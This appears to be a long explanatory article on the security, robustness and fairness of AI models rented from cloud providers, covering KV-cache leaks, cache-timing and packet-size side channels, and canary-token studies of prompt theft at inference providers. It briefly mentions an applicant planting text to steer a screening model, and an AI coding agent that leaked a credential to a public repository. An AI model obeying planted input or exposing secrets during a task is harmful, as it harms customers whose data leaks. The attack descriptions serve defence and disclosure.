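# Security, Robustness and Fairness Requirements for AI Models in Cloud Services

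## What a model in a cloud service is and what is required of it

A cloud-deployed model is a trained machine-learning model that runs on a provider's computers. Customers send it an input, such as a photograph or a page of text, over a network and pay for the answer. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (2020), a review of attacks on such services and defences against them, lists predictive analytics, face recognition and natural language services as typical offerings. Large language models, which read and write text, now make up much of the market.

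Customers rent because the machines are expensive. Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has over a trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, put the size of the weights at about 560 gigabytes. An H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres, holds about 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill seven of them and the model needs at least an eighth to have room for customers' text. Few firms have enough work to keep eight GPUs busy.

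A lender, for example, might use such a service to screen loan applications. Its software copies each application into a prompt (the text that a language model receives), adds an instruction, and sends the prompt to a hosted model. The model returns "flag" if the applicant seems likely to default and "pass" otherwise. The lender rejects most flagged applicants, so a false positive, in which the model flags someone who would have repaid, usually denies that person a loan. If the model passes someone who then defaults, the lender loses money. The applicant has no contract with the company that runs the model and probably does not know that it exists.

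### The path of a request

The lender can buy directly from an inference provider, the company whose machines run the model. It can also go through an aggregator, which takes requests through one interface and passes them on to many inference providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the providers behind an aggregator determine whether anyone logs a prompt and who can read it.

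By default, OpenRouter, one such aggregator, compares providers on actual price, speed, reliability and how often they reject requests. It then picks one at random, favouring the better ones, and tries another if the request fails. A single loan application may therefore reach two companies before it is answered. More precisely, OpenRouter picks an endpoint, the network address at which one provider offers one model, and a provider may have several endpoints for the same model. DeepInfra, for instance, offers Google's Gemma 4 31B at one endpoint that stores the model's numbers in eight bits each and at another that it labels "turbo". Storing the numbers at lower precision, called quantization, saves memory and time but can make some answers worse.

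The aggregator OpenRouter also stores metadata for every request, such as the token count and delay, but keeps the text itself only in stated cases, for example when the customer opts in. It screens requests for child sexual abuse material as they pass through and may retain what it flags. This screening is an example of a safety filter, which is software outside the model that checks prompts or answers and can block, keep or report them.

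The inference provider's web server receives the application and splits it into tokens, the units of text that language models read and write and that providers bill by. A token is often a word or part of one. The tokens go to a serving engine, the software that schedules requests, manages memory and runs the model on the GPUs. The engine sits between the web interface and the low-level GPU code (*LLM-Emu*, 2026). Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through one widely used engine, vLLM. When several copies of the engine are running, the server sends the application to the one with the lowest load, counting each waiting request four times as heavily as one already running. The application then waits in a queue until the scheduler finds memory for it.

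The model then works in two phases. During prefill it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, and during decode it writes the answer one token at a time. To write each new token, the model needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token before it. The engine stores these in a working memory, the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them each time. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, the number of layers in the model and their width. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one request of 64,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes on Tencent's model Hy3. That is roughly 150 kilobytes per token, so a loan application of 1,000 tokens would take up about 150 megabytes. vLLM allocates this memory in blocks of 16 tokens, so the application would need 63 blocks.

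The application usually shares the GPU. Each decode step reads the entire model from memory to produce one token, as *GAUSS* (2026) explains, so serving one request at a time leaves most of the processor idle. Engines therefore run many requests together and let new ones join after every step. Gordic describes how vLLM lays the requests end to end in one long "super sequence" and uses masks to mark which tokens belong together, so that each request uses only its own text. When several customers use the same engine, these masks separate one firm's loan application from another firm's medical question inside the GPU.

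When the model has finished, the engine turns the tokens back into text, and the server adds a count of the tokens used and sends the answer back the way the request came. The engine can also keep the cached blocks for later requests. The lender's instruction is the same every time, so an engine that has kept its blocks need not process it again. vLLM does this by default, and keeps blocks available after a request ends until it needs the space. In a trace of real traffic from AI agents, which send a growing conversation back to the model at every turn, Zou and colleagues found that 80.6% of requests could reuse at least 90% of their prompt. At Cloudflare, Chen and colleagues share the cache between machines and extend it from GPU memory to solid-state drives. The intermediate results of a loan application can therefore remain after the request ends and be stored on a machine that never handled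 it.

### Five facts about renting a model

The lender cannot inspect the model and sees only the text that goes in and comes out. Even if the weights are public and the lender has its own copy, it cannot directly check that the provider is running the same weights. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, concludes more generally that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is secure, accurate or fair, and harder still to do so over time.

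Many customers share the same hardware to reduce costs. Isolation, the guarantee that one customer's requests cannot reveal or affect another's, therefore depends on the serving engine and on whoever configured it.

The provider can read the data. Encryption protects an application on its way across the internet, but an ordinary server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. What the provider then does with the data depends mostly on its policy, and OpenRouter notes that each provider has its own. Some promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning that they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing. Others store them and may train on them, and OpenRouter's default setting allows such providers. Two models offered by the search company DuckDuckGo are an exception because they run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the host company,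 Tinfoil, cannot look into.

The provider can also change the model whenever the contract allows. Sometimes it announces the change. In November 2026, the inference provider Together AI (2026) stopped accepting new fine-tuning of MiniMax M3 and pointed customers to a successor, while existing versions kept running. With an aggregator, the model that responds can vary even if no one changes anything, because two applications that the lender sends in the same minute may reach endpoints of different precision unless the lender restricts the routing.

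Finally, anyone with an account can send queries, including the lender's competitors and fraudsters who want to test an application several hundred times before submitting it. NIST lists the theft of models and training data through endpoints as a common security concern.

### Secure, and against whom

NIST describes an AI system as secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. These three are the traditional goals of computer security.

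Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. The lender wants it for the applications, and the company that trained the model may want it for the weights. Exposing data breaks confidentiality even if no one steals it. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that a file store belonging to the AI platform 302.ai had left 17.6 million files open. Among them were over 144,000 logs of conversations with AI, which included personal details. No one confirmed malicious access, but people without permission could have read the logs.

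Integrity means that nobody can alter data or software without permission. It fails if someone changes the model's answer from "flag" to "pass" on its way back to the lender, or tampers with the model's weights, even if nothing leaks. Availability means that the service responds when customers need it. In June 2026 Cloudflare warned of possible errors from a version of Gemma 4 that it hosted, and declared the incident resolved two and a quarter hours later. A lender that depended on that model would have had to wait or find someone to read the applications.

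A security claim means little without a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model's internals: nothing in a black-box attack, something in a grey-box attack and everything in a white-box attack. An attacker who only has an account usually starts with black-box access. If the weights are public, however, they can download them and practise attacks on their own copy.

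The lender faces several attackers, and a defence against one may do nothing about another. An employee of the inference provider might read the logs, but will find little in them if the provider keeps its ZDR promise. ZDR does not stop a dishonest applicant, who has no account and no access to any machine but writes part of the prompt, and might add a sentence that steers the model towards "pass". NIST counts inputs designed to fool a model as a security concern, and they also belong to robustness. It is less confusing to reserve "security" for attackers who read, change or block what they should not, and to treat a misleading application as a test of robustness.

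### Robust, fair and trustworthy

NIST takes its definition of robustness from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which calls a system robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Another standard, ISO 25059, as quoted by the software-quality site arc42, uses the phrase "under any circumstances". No model could be shown to meet that requirement, because the testing would never end. A usable requirement specifies the circumstances and the permitted loss of performance. For example, the model's error rate should rise by no more than one percentage point when applicants misspell words, when economic conditions change, or when someone words an application to deceive. The formal definitions of robustness treat accidental and deliberate changes separately, because a model can handle spelling mistakes and still be deceived by a fraudster.

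Fairness is harder to define. NIST associates it with concerns for equality and equity and with harmful bias and discrimination, and adds that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications. These definitions may change, because NIST is revising the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which contains them, and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. Testing can start with a narrower notion, group fairness, which means equality between groups of people in some stated statistic. Suppose that 1,000 applicants from each of two districts would have repaid their loans, and that the model flags 50 in one district and 150 in the other. The false positive rates are 5% and 15%, so the model is unfair by that measure. Which statistic to use is disputed, and the formal definitions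 of fairness do not settle the question.

arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020* quotes a definition of trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The key word is "verifiable", and Germany's AIC4 catalogue, for example, gives auditors criteria for checking AI cloud services. NIST instead lists characteristics of trustworthiness, including security and fairness, and holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest of them.

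The lender's service could easily have one of these properties without the others. It would be secure but neither robust nor fair if the provider protected every application while the model, trained on salaried employees, misjudged the self-employed and flagged reliable payers from one district three times as often as those from another. It would be robust but neither fair nor secure if the model made the same decisions despite misspellings, recessions and attempted fraud, but some of those decisions were unfair and the applications sat in an open file store. It would meet a standard of group fairness but be neither robust nor secure if false positive rates matched across districts but doubled everywhere when applicants gave their monthly instead of annual income, and the provider's staff passed the logs around.

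Under the ISO definition, trustworthiness depends on whose expectations count. If the lender expects only an answer within two seconds, and can check this by timing the answers, the service is trustworthy to the lender even if it leaks information, breaks and discriminates. NIST's definition rules this out, and it is the better guide when the model's decisions affect people who were never asked what they expected. The reverse is probably more common in the cloud, where a model may be secure, robust and fair but its provider offers no evidence that outsiders can check.

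### The model and the service around it

Some of these properties belong to the model's weights and others to the service around them. Copying the weights to another company's machines would also transfer the model's accuracy, its false positive rate for each district, its susceptibility to certain misleading phrases, and any training records it has memorised. The logs, passwords, filters, queue and staff would stay with the original service. For example, one of the two models in DuckDuckGo's arrangement with Tinfoil is gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Whether the host can read the prompts depends entirely on where those weights run.

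The division between model and service helps locate faults, although the two overlap in places. A provider that quantizes a model changes its weights for the sake of the service, and the lender decides for itself what to do with a flag. Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) reports that on 26 May 2026 Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which sits between customers and models, had trouble scanning certain prompts for sensitive data for 21 minutes. Testing a model would not have caught this fault, because it was in the gateway. ISO (2022) defines trustworthiness for "systems and their associated services", which covers both the model and the service.

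A more serious case involved Together AI. An AI coding agent pushed a credential, in effect a password for software, to a public code repository. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts that customers had sent to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, and then tried out secrets found in them. The samples dated from June and July 2026. The outsider did not need to fool or query any of the models. If the lender had been one of those customers, its applicants' financial details could have been exposed even if its model had passed every test of accuracy, robustness and fairness.

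## Keeping customers' data apart on shared machines

The outsider at Together AI needed a leaked credential, but on shared machines one customer can receive another's data without any theft if the software mixes up their requests. Isolation is supposed to prevent this.

To test for isolation, one has to define it by what a customer can observe. Suppose that customer A sends a fixed set of requests, r_A, while customer B sends either r_B or some other set, r_B′. Let O_A stand for everything A gets back, including the text, error codes, token counts and delays. Isolation holds if the probabilities of A's observations are the same whichever set B sends:

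P(O_A | r_A, r_B) = P(O_A | r_A, r_B′)

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. No shared service fully meets it, because A waits longer when B sends more. A workable requirement applies the equation only to sets of requests that put the same load on the machines. A's delays may then depend on how much B sends, but not on the content of B's requests.

A service can fail to keep customers' data apart in two ways. In a direct leak, customer B's text appears in customer A's answer. In a side channel, A's answer is correct, but its timing or size reveals something about B's text. An eavesdropper who isn't a customer can also use a side channel by watching encrypted traffic. A direct leak can expose whole passages to someone who never looked for them, while a side channel usually only confirms or refutes a guess.

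### The leak at Cloudflare

From 27 August to 9 September 2026, some customers using GLM-5.3, a coding model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Cloudflare's Workers AI service received text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source serving engine. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) and Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), both based on that report, give the details.

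Cloudflare ran prefill and decode on separate pools of GPUs. Chen and colleagues explain that computing power usually limits prefill while memory limits decode, so separating the two stages makes better use of each GPU. After prefill, the engine has to copy the KV cache to the decode machines. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one computer writes straight into another's memory.

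The engine does not clear the cache's blocks (called pages) between requests, and new data overwrites the old. According to KIberblick, this is common in serving engines because it saves time. The practice is safe as long as the engine never reads a page before writing the current request's data to it.

Cloudflare advertises a context window, the longest text the model accepts, of 1,048,576 tokens for GLM-5.3. The cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280, or 65% of that. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but assumed that SGLang would reject longer prompts with an error. A prompt of 700,000 tokens instead took the following course:

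1. SGLang marked the request as rejected and replaced the prompt with a placeholder of one token.
2. A later check tested whether the request had finished, but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request went on to the decode machines.
3. The prefill machines processed the placeholder and wrote one page.
4. The decode machines read all the pages reserved for the request. If each page held 16 tokens, as in vLLM, a prompt of this length would need 43,750 pages, and all but one could contain remnants of earlier requests.
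5. The model used these remnants as if they were the customer's own text and wrote a fluent answer. The server returned it with HTTP status code 200, which means success.

The remnants came from requests that other customers had sent to the same model shortly before. A lender whose applications run to 1,000 tokens could not have triggered the fault, but text from its applications could have been among the remnants. The lender would not have noticed, because the text would have appeared in another customer's answer. A promise of zero data retention would not have prevented this, because the remnants were in working memory, not a log.

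In all, 155 responses contained other customers' data, all of them to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. Cloudflare found no evidence of deliberate exploitation, and the affected requests looked like ordinary use of long prompts. The number was small because few customers send prompts that long. An attacker who knew of the fault could have increased the number cheaply, since a prompt just over that length costs about 95 cents at Cloudflare's list price of $1.40 per million input tokens.

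### Why nobody caught it earlier

Digital Matters reports that Cloudflare's tests before launch covered status codes and streaming output, while KIberblick mentions status codes and speed. By both accounts, the tests did not check the content of the answers. A leaking request passed because it returned a success code and a normal stream of text. A tester could have found the fault by hiding a known fact in a 700,000-token prompt, asking the model for it and reading the answer.

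On 6 July, seven weeks before the launch, another SGLang user had publicly reported the bug, but as a fault that produced nonsense rather than as a data leak. The two are easy to confuse because the bug breaches confidentiality only when strangers share a machine. On a machine with one user, leftover pages contain that user's own earlier requests, so the bug looks like a problem with answer quality. Cloudflare was aware of the general danger, and on 3 August its *Smaller, faster, safer* described hundreds of requests sharing one physical KV cache, with integrity checks to protect it.

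Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security faults. The next day Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC. The model returned at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine.

Cloudflare was much slower to tell the public. Digital Matters notes that the status page for 9 September listed "increased errors" and did not mention exposed data. Cloudflare published its full account almost seven weeks later, on the same day as a post by the SGLang team. The account does not mention whether Cloudflare contacted the customers whose text had leaked. The company may not have been able to identify them all, since text left in memory does not necessarily show whose it was.

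### Old data and late writes

Cloudflare enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, roughly twice the context window. Its engineers now compare the two sizes before each deployment, and the patched SGLang rejects over-long prompts before any data moves between machines. The larger cache alone would have prevented these 155 responses. The patch also protects operators who make the same mistake, which is easy to repeat because the space left for the cache depends on the weights, their precision and how the model is split across GPUs. KIberblick advises checking the cache size in the engine's start-up log after changing any of these.

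The SGLang team also found a related group of faults, which it calls "distributed use-after-free". If a customer cancels a request while the prefill machines are still sending its cache, the decode machine can release the pages and give them to another customer's request before the last of the cancelled data arrives. That data then overwrites part of the new owner's cache. Unlike the uncleared data in Cloudflare's leak, this data arrives after the page has been reassigned. The late write can reveal the first customer's text and corrupt the second customer's answer, so it threatens both confidentiality and integrity.

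According to KIberblick, default configurations had been vulnerable since the 0.4 series of early 2025. The faults affect installations that run prefill and decode on separate servers and transfer the cache with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. Version 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL by default, while MORI requires version 0.5.22, released on 19 October 2026. A few corrections came only in version 0.5.23. A single server that does not transfer its cache is not affected.

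Clearing each page before reuse would have stopped Cloudflare's leak. The model would have read blank memory and probably written a poor answer, but it could not have repeated another customer's text. Clearing does not stop a late write, which arrives after the page is clean. To guard against late writes, the engine has to hold back a page until every transfer into it has ended, or check the data that has arrived. SGLang can check the data with a checksum, a short number computed from the data that almost always changes if the data changes. The decode machine compares checksums to see whether the transferred cache is intact. The option is off by default because it takes extra work, and it does not yet cover every model architecture.

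A stricter engine can also correct an operator's false assumptions. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) describes the 4 December release as a step towards clearer rules for compatibility and upgrades. The Korean summary *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026) explains that the engine now refuses some settings that it used to adjust or ignore with only a warning. However, the new router that distributes requests among servers does not check customers' API keys (the passwords that identify their software) or limit how fast they send requests, so anyone who rents out a model through it has to add both.

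Leftover data can also be exposed on disk. On 24 September 2026, a month before its report on GLM-5.3, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a fault in Containers, a service on which customers run their own software. Researchers at the company Accomplish had found that a customer could come across data left on disk by earlier workloads. As with GPU memory, storage passed from one customer to the next without being cleared. However, a customer can read leftover files directly, whereas the KV cache holds numbers that the model first has to turn back into text. Operators of shared computers have dealt with leftover data for decades, but serving engines are newer, and their designers left pages uncleared for speed.

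### What response time reveals

A prompt cache can leak information even when the engine works as designed. If all customers share the blocks that the engine keeps for later requests, the sender of a prompt can tell from a fast response that someone recently sent a prompt with the same prefix. The difference is large enough to measure over the internet. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026) reports that a request whose text is in the cache can be 10 to 40 times faster than one whose text is not. At that rate, a 400-millisecond prefill would take only 10 to 40 milliseconds.

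Suppose a fraudster knows the lender's instruction and the layout of its form, and wants to find out whether someone has applied for a loan. The fraudster sends the same model the instruction, followed by a form with that person's name and details. A fast response suggests that the lender has recently sent the same text. A slow response means that the lender has not, or that the engine has since discarded the pages. The fraudster has to guess the text exactly, because one different token near the start makes all later pages useless.

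The cache matches text page by page, which makes guessing easier. Suppose the form gives the applicant's income and then the size of the loan, each with 1,000 plausible values, and the two numbers fall on different pages. An attacker who can tell how many pages matched can find the income first and then the loan, in at most 2,000 guesses, whereas testing both together might take a million. obormot likens this to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks texts to encrypt and studies the results.

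In practice, one extra page of 16 tokens saves so little time that ordinary network delays can hide the difference from an attacker. Each guess also leaves its own copy in the cache, so repeating a guess to get a better measurement produces a fast response whether or not the lender ever sent the text. The attacker has to vary the test or wait until the engine discards the copy. The GPU maker NVIDIA also warns that if an engine discards the pages that have gone unused the longest, an attacker can work out how recently and how often someone sent a text. The exposed text may include details that the customer's software adds, such as dates, and even privileged system data.

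In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University measured how common shared caches were. They sent each provider long prompts of random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent. They then timed the responses to prompts with the same prefix sent from another account, and to new random prompts that could not be in any cache. If the provider did not share its cache between customers, the two sets of times should follow the same distribution, so they ran a statistical test for a difference. They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers and found that 7 of those, including OpenAI, shared the cache between customers.

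The team told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes. Some stopped sharing caches between organisations and others described their caching more openly. The audit proved that information crossed between accounts, so isolation had failed. It did not show that anyone had used the method to learn a real customer's secrets. The researchers knew exactly which text to look for, and learning a secret without that knowledge is harder. Customers can now run this kind of test on a managed provider themselves, using the tool and instructions in obormot's April 2026 post.

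An attacker may not need to measure response times if the provider charges less for cached tokens. For GLM-5.3, Cloudflare charges $0.26 per million input tokens already in the cache and $1.40 per million new ones, so a customer can tell from the bill how much of a prompt was cached. If a provider with such prices shared its cache between customers, an attacker could learn the same thing from the bill as from response times, without the noise.

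The most direct defence, which NVIDIA recommends, is a separate cache for each customer. The engine labels each entry with the customer's identity, so a fraudster's guess can never match the lender's pages. This is somewhat slower, because the engine has to process the same text again for each customer who sends it. Some designs therefore share only text that a detector classes as harmless, but they can expose private text that the detector misses. Separate caches would not have prevented the GLM-5.3 leak if the pages still returned to a common pool without being cleared.

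The lender can also protect itself by placing a unique session identifier early in the prompt, as NVIDIA suggests, so that every page after it differs from what an outsider could guess. If the lender instead uses one long secret string for all its applications, it can still reuse its own cached instruction, and an attacker who does not know the string cannot match it.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

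An eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider or whoever runs the office Wi-Fi, can learn about a model's answers without an account with the model's provider or a shared GPU. Encryption hides the words in an answer but not the number of bytes sent. Many services stream each token as soon as the model has written it, and if every token travels in its own packet, the packet's size reveals the token's length. The lender happens to be safe from this because "flag" and "pass" both have four letters. If it had chosen "reject" and "approve", anyone watching the connection could have worked out its decisions from the packet sizes.

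*Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (Martinho and Chen) describes an attack by researchers at Ben-Gurion University. The attackers record the encrypted stream of a model's answer, work out the length of each token, and use specially trained language models to guess the text from the sequence of lengths. Longer answers reveal more. Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of padding to each token, so that the size of a packet no longer matches the length of the token inside.

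In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tried the easier task of recognising a conversation's topic rather than its wording. They asked models many questions about a sensitive topic, money laundering, mixed with unrelated ones. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted packets and the times between them, and trained classifiers to pick out the sensitive conversations. The attack worked on most of the 28 models they tried. For many models, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An authority that monitors a whole network could use such a tool to choose whom to investigate, although it would miss most of the people it was looking for.

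McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences: random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. Padding, for example, disguises packet sizes but not the time between packets. After the researchers' warning, several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, added text of random length to their streamed responses. The lender has a simpler remedy, because it needs only one word and gains nothing from streaming. If it requests the whole answer at once, padded to a fixed size, an eavesdropper learns little beyond when the lender sent an application, roughly how long the application was, and how long the model took to answer.

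## What providers and middlemen do with customers' data

The companies that carry a message can read it, while an eavesdropper on the network has to guess its content from the size of its packets. Ordinary internet encryption protects one connection at a time, so the aggregator decrypts the lender's loan application, chooses a provider and encrypts the application again for the next stage. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, notes that every company on the route can see the whole prompt and answer.

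### Who can read a prompt

The lender may have a contract only with the aggregator. Beyond it, an application can reach:

- **Other routers and resellers.** Some routers pass requests to a marketplace, where the seller with the lowest price gets the work.
- **The inference provider.** Its web servers and security software process the text, and its staff may have access to the logs.
- **The provider's suppliers.** The prompt samples stolen from Together AI were in a private store at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.
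- **The model's developer.** Some companies that appear to run a model actually forward requests to the firm that made it.

Anyone who breaks into a provider's or middleman's systems can read the customer data passing through them, and a court can order either company to hand over the data it has stored.

### What zero data retention covers

*OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes OpenRouter's version of zero data retention (ZDR) as requiring that neither OpenRouter nor the provider keep or reuse the data. A company that promises this can still read the text while processing it and may keep metadata such as token counts. The promise binds only the company that receives the request. If that company forwards the request to another, the second company may not have made any such promise.

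When a company keeps its promise of zero data retention (ZDR), it can protect customers from court orders to preserve their logs. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with a ZDR agreement, because it had no logs of theirs to preserve.

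Customers can easily choose the wrong setting. On OpenRouter, turning off training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains that customers who want to exclude both have to change the data-collection setting from "allow" to "deny", or restrict each request to zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints.

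A lender cannot tell from a model's answers whether the provider stores the lender's prompts. To test a provider's promise not to store them, someone has to send text that reveals who has read it.

### Two million prompts with bait

HD Moore of the industrial security company Dragos ran such a test from July to November 2026 and published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). The team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each with its own fake secrets, called canary tokens. These included web addresses, passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action.

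Each secret appeared in only one request, so any use of it meant that someone or something had read that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could link each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting. To trace the routes, Dragos put the address of an image on its own server into each request, so that any system fetching the image revealed its network address. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router wraps the next one's error message in its own, which exposes the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

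Most seriously, attackers were stealing data from at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker copied every request sent in those periods. According to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (Khandelwal, 2026), the attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create new users to keep access. Attackers made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the stolen keys. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, because a single rented server used secrets sent to both.

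Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the provider's system. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, but if it is correct, the theft happened before any retention setting could take effect. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches were marked ZDR.

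In the second finding, sellers on an inference marketplace read customers' prompts without breaking into anything. They offered models at the lowest prices and switched on request logging. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. Another router had been sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers, and said that it stopped after Dragos contacted it. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which would double the length of a typical loan application and give the model text the lender had never seen.

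Dragos also found that some companies ignored privacy settings. Between July and October, the systems of a Chinese AI lab opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. Dragos saw the same behaviour with prompts sent to US companies that resell the lab's models, so choosing an American host did not keep the text from the lab. Twenty-four days after one request, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. US companies also kept addresses, and one large provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

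### What the bait could not catch

The experiment detects reading only when someone uses the bait. Suppose that a thief copies a share c of the prompts sent to a provider and independently tries a share u of the secrets in them. The probability that n prompts raise no alarm is

(1 − cu)ⁿ

If the thief copies everything and tries one key in 100, then 300 prompts will raise an alarm with a probability of about 95%. If the thief never tries a key, u is zero and even two million prompts will raise no alarm. A company that trains on prompts or stores them for later sale can therefore escape detection. Dexter (2026), in *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора*, reports that a Chinese router sold a researcher six terabytes of data from users of Anthropic's model Claude, including keys to systems at Xiaomi, Huawei and government bodies.

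Three is therefore the minimum number of breached providers, but it can't be used to estimate how common breaches are, because Dragos did not choose its routes at random from the market. The providers handled the bait together with real requests, so the attackers almost certainly copied real requests too, but nobody knows how many.

Some kinds of bait are also stronger evidence than others. A stranger has no innocent reason to log in with an AWS key found in a prompt. A visit to a web address is more ambiguous, because search tools and security scanners open links automatically. It proves that a machine extracted the address, and a visit days later suggests that the machine stored it, but neither shows that a person read the prompt. The lab's two figures show that the privacy flag gave little or no protection, but not that flagged requests attracted extra attention, since flagged and unflagged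 requests may have taken different routes.

The lender's applications contain names and incomes rather than cloud keys, so a thief who wanted that data would have no reason to touch Dragos's bait. The lender could instead send an occasional application from an invented person whose email address exists nowhere else. Any message to that address would show that someone had read the application, although receiving no messages would again not prove that nobody had.

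### How the companies responded

OpenRouter announced on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. Dragos had found problems at some of the providers behind these endpoints, and OpenRouter removed the others as a precaution. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting the bait method for continuous use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. An endpoint must pass validation before it regains ZDR status.

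Dragos and OpenRouter each listed three providers without naming them, and neither said whether the lists match. OpenRouter offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers, so most providers stayed. Rašić concludes that customers should choose exact providers themselves, and calls the affair a system working as designed rather than a security breach. That description fits the marketplace sellers but overlooks the three break-ins, which can happen even to an honest provider.

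*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter had already emailed customers to warn that third parties might have read their prompts to models from the Chinese company MiniMax, along with the answers. Test links had been opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests, and OpenRouter advised customers to replace their keys. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) notes that Reuters published Dragos's findings about MiniMax on 26 November.

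MiniMax had replied two days earlier that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, and had stored the addresses in security logs and opened some of them automatically. The company switched off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded addresses. It said it had logged only web and IP addresses and had found no sign that other content had reached third parties.

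A security scanner would explain the automatic visits, but not the link in the Feishu chat or the attempts to download private code. A scan two days or more after the request is also too late to protect the sender. Tahir (2026), in *MiniMax data exposure warning*, reports that the download attempts began after the link-opening stopped on 22 October, and that MiniMax did not comment on either matter.

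Dragos infers from the Feishu link that someone had a stored copy of the full prompt, because Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters. The evidence doesn't establish this, since MiniMax admits to keeping a log of web addresses, which could have supplied the complete link without the rest of the prompt. Staff investigating Dragos's complaint might even have posted the link. Keeping it was still harmful, because a private link often gives access to the linked document.

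Other companies' notices show how requests ended up where customers had not sent them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that the inference provider Novita said a routing error had sent more requests for MiniMax models than intended to MiniMax's own service. Atlas Cloud, a US reseller, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had submitted as exposed. Together AI's stolen samples came mainly from four days in June and July, and the company has made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts.

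### Open storage, open servers and stolen accounts

Many exposures don't require a skilled attacker. According to Tech Times UK, the file store that 302.ai left open held 22.7 terabytes of data, including the AI chat logs and customer-support logs from a seller of sex dolls. A canary token would have detected a visitor there only if the visitor had found and used it.

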